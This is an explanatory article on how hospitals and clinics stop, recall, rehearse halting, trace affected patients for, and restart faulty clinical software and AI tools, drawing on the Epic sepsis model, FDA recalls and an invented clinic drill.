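How soon a hospital noticed the change would have depended on what it measured. Two weeks after the first case, the number of alerts was only 6% above its highest level before the pandemic, because hospitals had far fewer patients. But the share of patients with an alert had already risen to 15%, from 9% or 10% over the previous two months. A hospital that tracked the share might have acted a week or more before Michigan did, although these are combined figures and Michigan's own may have looked different.

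It is less clear that the alerts were wrong. Wong and colleagues didn't test the model's accuracy, and they note that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. More of them may have needed attention. But even accurate alerts can overload nurses, and many hospitals respond to a sepsis alert as if the infection were bacterial, which may not suit a patient with COVID-19. Stopping the alerts was a reasonable decision under uncertainty. Neither paper reports what replaced them or whether the hospital switched them back on. One author of the 2021 letter chaired the committee that made the decision.

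Finlayson and colleagues used the experience to write a checklist, which calls for front-line clinicians to report changes that might disrupt a model's performance, such as new laboratory tests, new kinds of patient or new treatments. The committee should tell clinicians what happened to their reports, because nurses who hear nothing back may not report the next problem.

A less deliberate way to stop alerts is to mute them for a while, which many hospitals let staff do with Epic's sepsis model. A later study, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the model's second version at one regional health system and found that its accuracy was close to chance once muting was taken into account. Muting after early false alarms probably silenced later alerts, when patients were closer to developing sepsis. The health system hadn't recalibrated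 the model to its own patients, and doing so might have improved the result. Still, anyone who blocks an AI for one patient should set a time to reconsider.

Staff can also ignore an alert. At one major health system, they acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. A health system in this position has largely lost the alert, although nobody decided to turn it off, set a date for doing so or arranged a fallback.

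### Recalls and withdrawals since then

Recent American recalls show in more detail how manufacturers stop or correct a product. The records below cover medical software that isn't described as AI, but a hospital would face the same problems with an AI product.

The most serious case involved a service run by Philips and its subsidiary Braemar that analyses heart recordings from patients who wear a monitor at home. From July 2022 to July 2024, the software ran with one analysis step disabled that should have been on. As a result, some abnormal heart rhythms never reached a technician for review, including some that should have prompted a call to the patient's doctor. FDA received reports of 109 injuries and two deaths related to the problem.

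Philips found the fault itself and later said that the service was working normally. The company sent letters to customers on 18 December 2024, according to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024), though Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Philips cardiac telemetry recall over unflagged ECG alerts* dates the first warning to November. Either way, doctors heard about the two-year fault several months after it ended. The recall covered 41,282 customers. Philips offered to reprocess the old recordings, and each doctor could choose this for all, some or none of their patients.

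The iLet insulin pump had the opposite problem, a fallback that started when it shouldn't. In some versions of its software, delayed readings from one glucose sensor could make the pump switch to dosing without sensor readings. It then gave only background insulin and the meal doses the wearer asked for, and didn't correct high or low glucose unless the wearer entered a blood reading. The fault could lead to dangerously high or low blood sugar, so a false stop can do serious harm even when the device has a fallback.

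FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026) reports that the manufacturer emailed customers on 12 March 2026 and asked them to install a new version through a phone app. The record covers 1,080 pumps and lists the cause as software change control, but it does not include who noticed the fault or when. Each wearer had to install the update, so the email alone did not protect them.

Two manufacturers acted in December 2025 because a condition for using their software was missing:

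- Focalyx advised customers to stop using its software for prostate biopsies because accessories might not work properly with Windows 10. RegDataLab's *Z-1243-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2026) lists 18 units and gives a clear condition for restarting, which is that someone has verified the device with Windows 11.
- Siemens began to remove three brain-scan applications from certain CT scanners because they lacked FDA clearance, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1242-2026* (2026). That notice mentions no malfunction and no replacement.

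An AI tool is easiest to stop before launch. Patient Safety Learning (2026) reported in April that Frimley Health, in England, had paused a planned trial of Epic's AI note-taking tool because it hadn't been through the trust's internal checks. Doctors could keep writing notes as before, and the trust didn't have to trace any patients.

### Rehearsing a stop

A clinic that has never used its stop control can only guess how long a stop takes. Hospitals have learned this from ordinary computer failures. Larsen and colleagues (2018) searched about 80,000 American safety reports and found 76 that described a problem while the electronic health record was down. Staff had no downtime procedure or didn't follow it in 35 of these, and carried it out successfully in only 21. Nearly half of the 76 reports concerned laboratory orders and results. The invented clinic faces the same risk, because its doctors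 need kidney tests to renew prescriptions by hand.

ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, ranked the sudden loss of health records and other systems second among its technology hazards for 2026, according to HealthLeaders. An AI failure may be harder to rehearse than a system outage, because staff first have to notice that something is wrong.

The invented clinic could hold a drill on an ordinary Wednesday that only the safety lead, an extra doctor and a pharmacist know about in advance. At ten o'clock, the pharmacist reports three odd renewals for fictional patients. Staff respond as they would to a real fault and halt the service for an hour. The extra doctor handles urgent requests and can call off the drill if patients are waiting too long. For insulin pumps or sepsis alerts, a hospital should use a simulation rather than run the drill on live systems.

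An observer writes down the times. The invented results might look like this:

| Interval | Time | What the clinic learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First report to reaching someone with authority | 50 minutes | The duty doctor's number on the list was out of date |
| Reaching that person to the decision | 20 minutes | The doctor wasn't sure they were allowed to stop the service |
| Decision to the last connected system confirming the halt | 6 minutes | The control works |
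| Halt to the first renewal by hand | 35 minutes | Nobody could find the list of waiting patients |
| Halt to a full list of affected patients | 3 hours | Only one person knew how to search the log |

This drill starts with a report, so it skips detection, the step that matters most. To test detection as well, the safety lead could put false figures on the monitoring screen one morning, such as 60 flagged renewals where staff would expect 100, and time how long it takes somebody to ask about them. The lead should restore the true figures after an agreed time, because the false ones could hide a real fault.

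The clinic also has to find out whether its staff can still renew prescriptions without the service. The fall in unaided detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres is one reason not to assume they can. Each doctor could handle ten old requests by hand, including one for a patient whose kidneys have got worse, while someone records the time and the mistakes. The plan for a stop at noon allowed two minutes per renewal. If doctors need four, 550 patients would be waiting at six o'clock instead of 460. New staff should take the test first because they may never have renewed a prescription by hand at this clinic.

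Nobody seems to have established how often to hold such drills. Twice a year would be a reasonable start, with an extra one after a major update or a change of duty staff. The clinic should repeat a drill soon after fixing the problems it found, to check that the fixes work, for example that somebody answers the numbers on a corrected phone list.

### Finding the affected patients

Once the service has stopped, the clinic has to check the roughly 810 renewals that went out and find the 81 patients whose renewals were wrong. If patients collect their tablets two hours after a renewal, about 61 of the 81 already have theirs. The other 20 prescriptions are probably still at the pharmacy, which can hold them.

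At two minutes each, checking all 810 renewals would take 27 hours. A good log can shorten this. Suppose the fault affects only patients of the laboratory that changed its units, who account for 15 renewals an hour. The clinic can then start with about 120 cases, which take four hours to check. It should find nearly all of the 65 or so wrong renewals the fault caused. It can check patients on the most dangerous drugs first.

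The search should go back to when the fault began, which may be well before anyone noticed it. If nobody can establish that time, the search should go back to the last successful check. The clinic can't rely on patients to come forward. Joyce and colleagues note that clinical AI is often invisible to patients, who may report that something went wrong without knowing software was involved.

Someone then has to contact each affected patient, explain what happened, and arrange a new prescription or a blood test if necessary. The Philips recall left doctors to choose which patients' recordings to reprocess. This lets doctors use their knowledge of the patients, but a doctor who has retired or overlooks the letter may not choose any. The clinic should keep a list with a named person and an outcome for every patient, and count "no answer" as unfinished.

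### Restarting

Pressure to restart builds quickly because the backlog grows every hour. The clinic should write its restart conditions before it needs them, and the safety lead should approve a restart only when all of them are met.

The first condition is that the cause is known. It isn't enough for the company to report that it has restarted the server and it looks fine, because an intermittent fault can disappear for a day. Until someone finds the cause, the clinic should only use an earlier version that worked properly or restart tasks that the fault clearly didn't affect.

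Before restarting the system, the clinic should also review the affected patients, or at least find them all and deal with the urgent cases. The review protects those patients and helps test the explanation for the errors. If the clinic blames the laboratory's units but a dozen wrong renewals involve other laboratories, something else is wrong too.

Next, the company runs the corrected software on past cases, without sending anything to a pharmacy. It should include the renewals that went wrong and a larger set that went right, because a repair can change more than intended. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an update to software that measures lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. When a department ran the old and new versions on the same scans, the counts of nodules differed in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up.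 The clinic should ask the company to explain every renewal on which the old and corrected versions differ.

People who don't run the service day to day should check these results, because the team that deploys it may have promised colleagues that it would be back by Monday. Joyce and colleagues recommend that the team overseeing a tool share as few members as possible with the team that deploys it.

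The restart should begin under closer oversight. A doctor could approve the first 100 renewals before they go out, which takes ten hours at six minutes each. If the error rate is back to 2%, the doctor should find about two errors, and the chance of finding six or more is only 1.5%. If the rate is still 10%, that chance is 94%, provided the doctor spots every error. The clinic could therefore stop again at the sixth error. After a good result, it might read a larger sample than usual for a few weeks and then return to normal supervision.

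Finally, the clinic has to report what happened, and it shouldn't wait until the restart to do so. EU law sets its own duties for serious incidents. In the United Kingdom, the Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to use their hospital's incident system and to report to the national medicines and devices regulator, whether or not the vendor does. In the United States, ECRI widened its reporting network in August 2026 to cover AI errors, malfunctions and near misses, according to HIT Consultant.

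Duke Health has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety reports. When someone uses the flag, a clinician with AI expertise investigates with the people responsible for the tool. They record the severity, the cause and what they did about it, even if nobody was harmed. A report from the invented clinic should include the software version, the time the fault began and the kind of patient it affected, so that another clinic with the same version can check its own renewals the same day.
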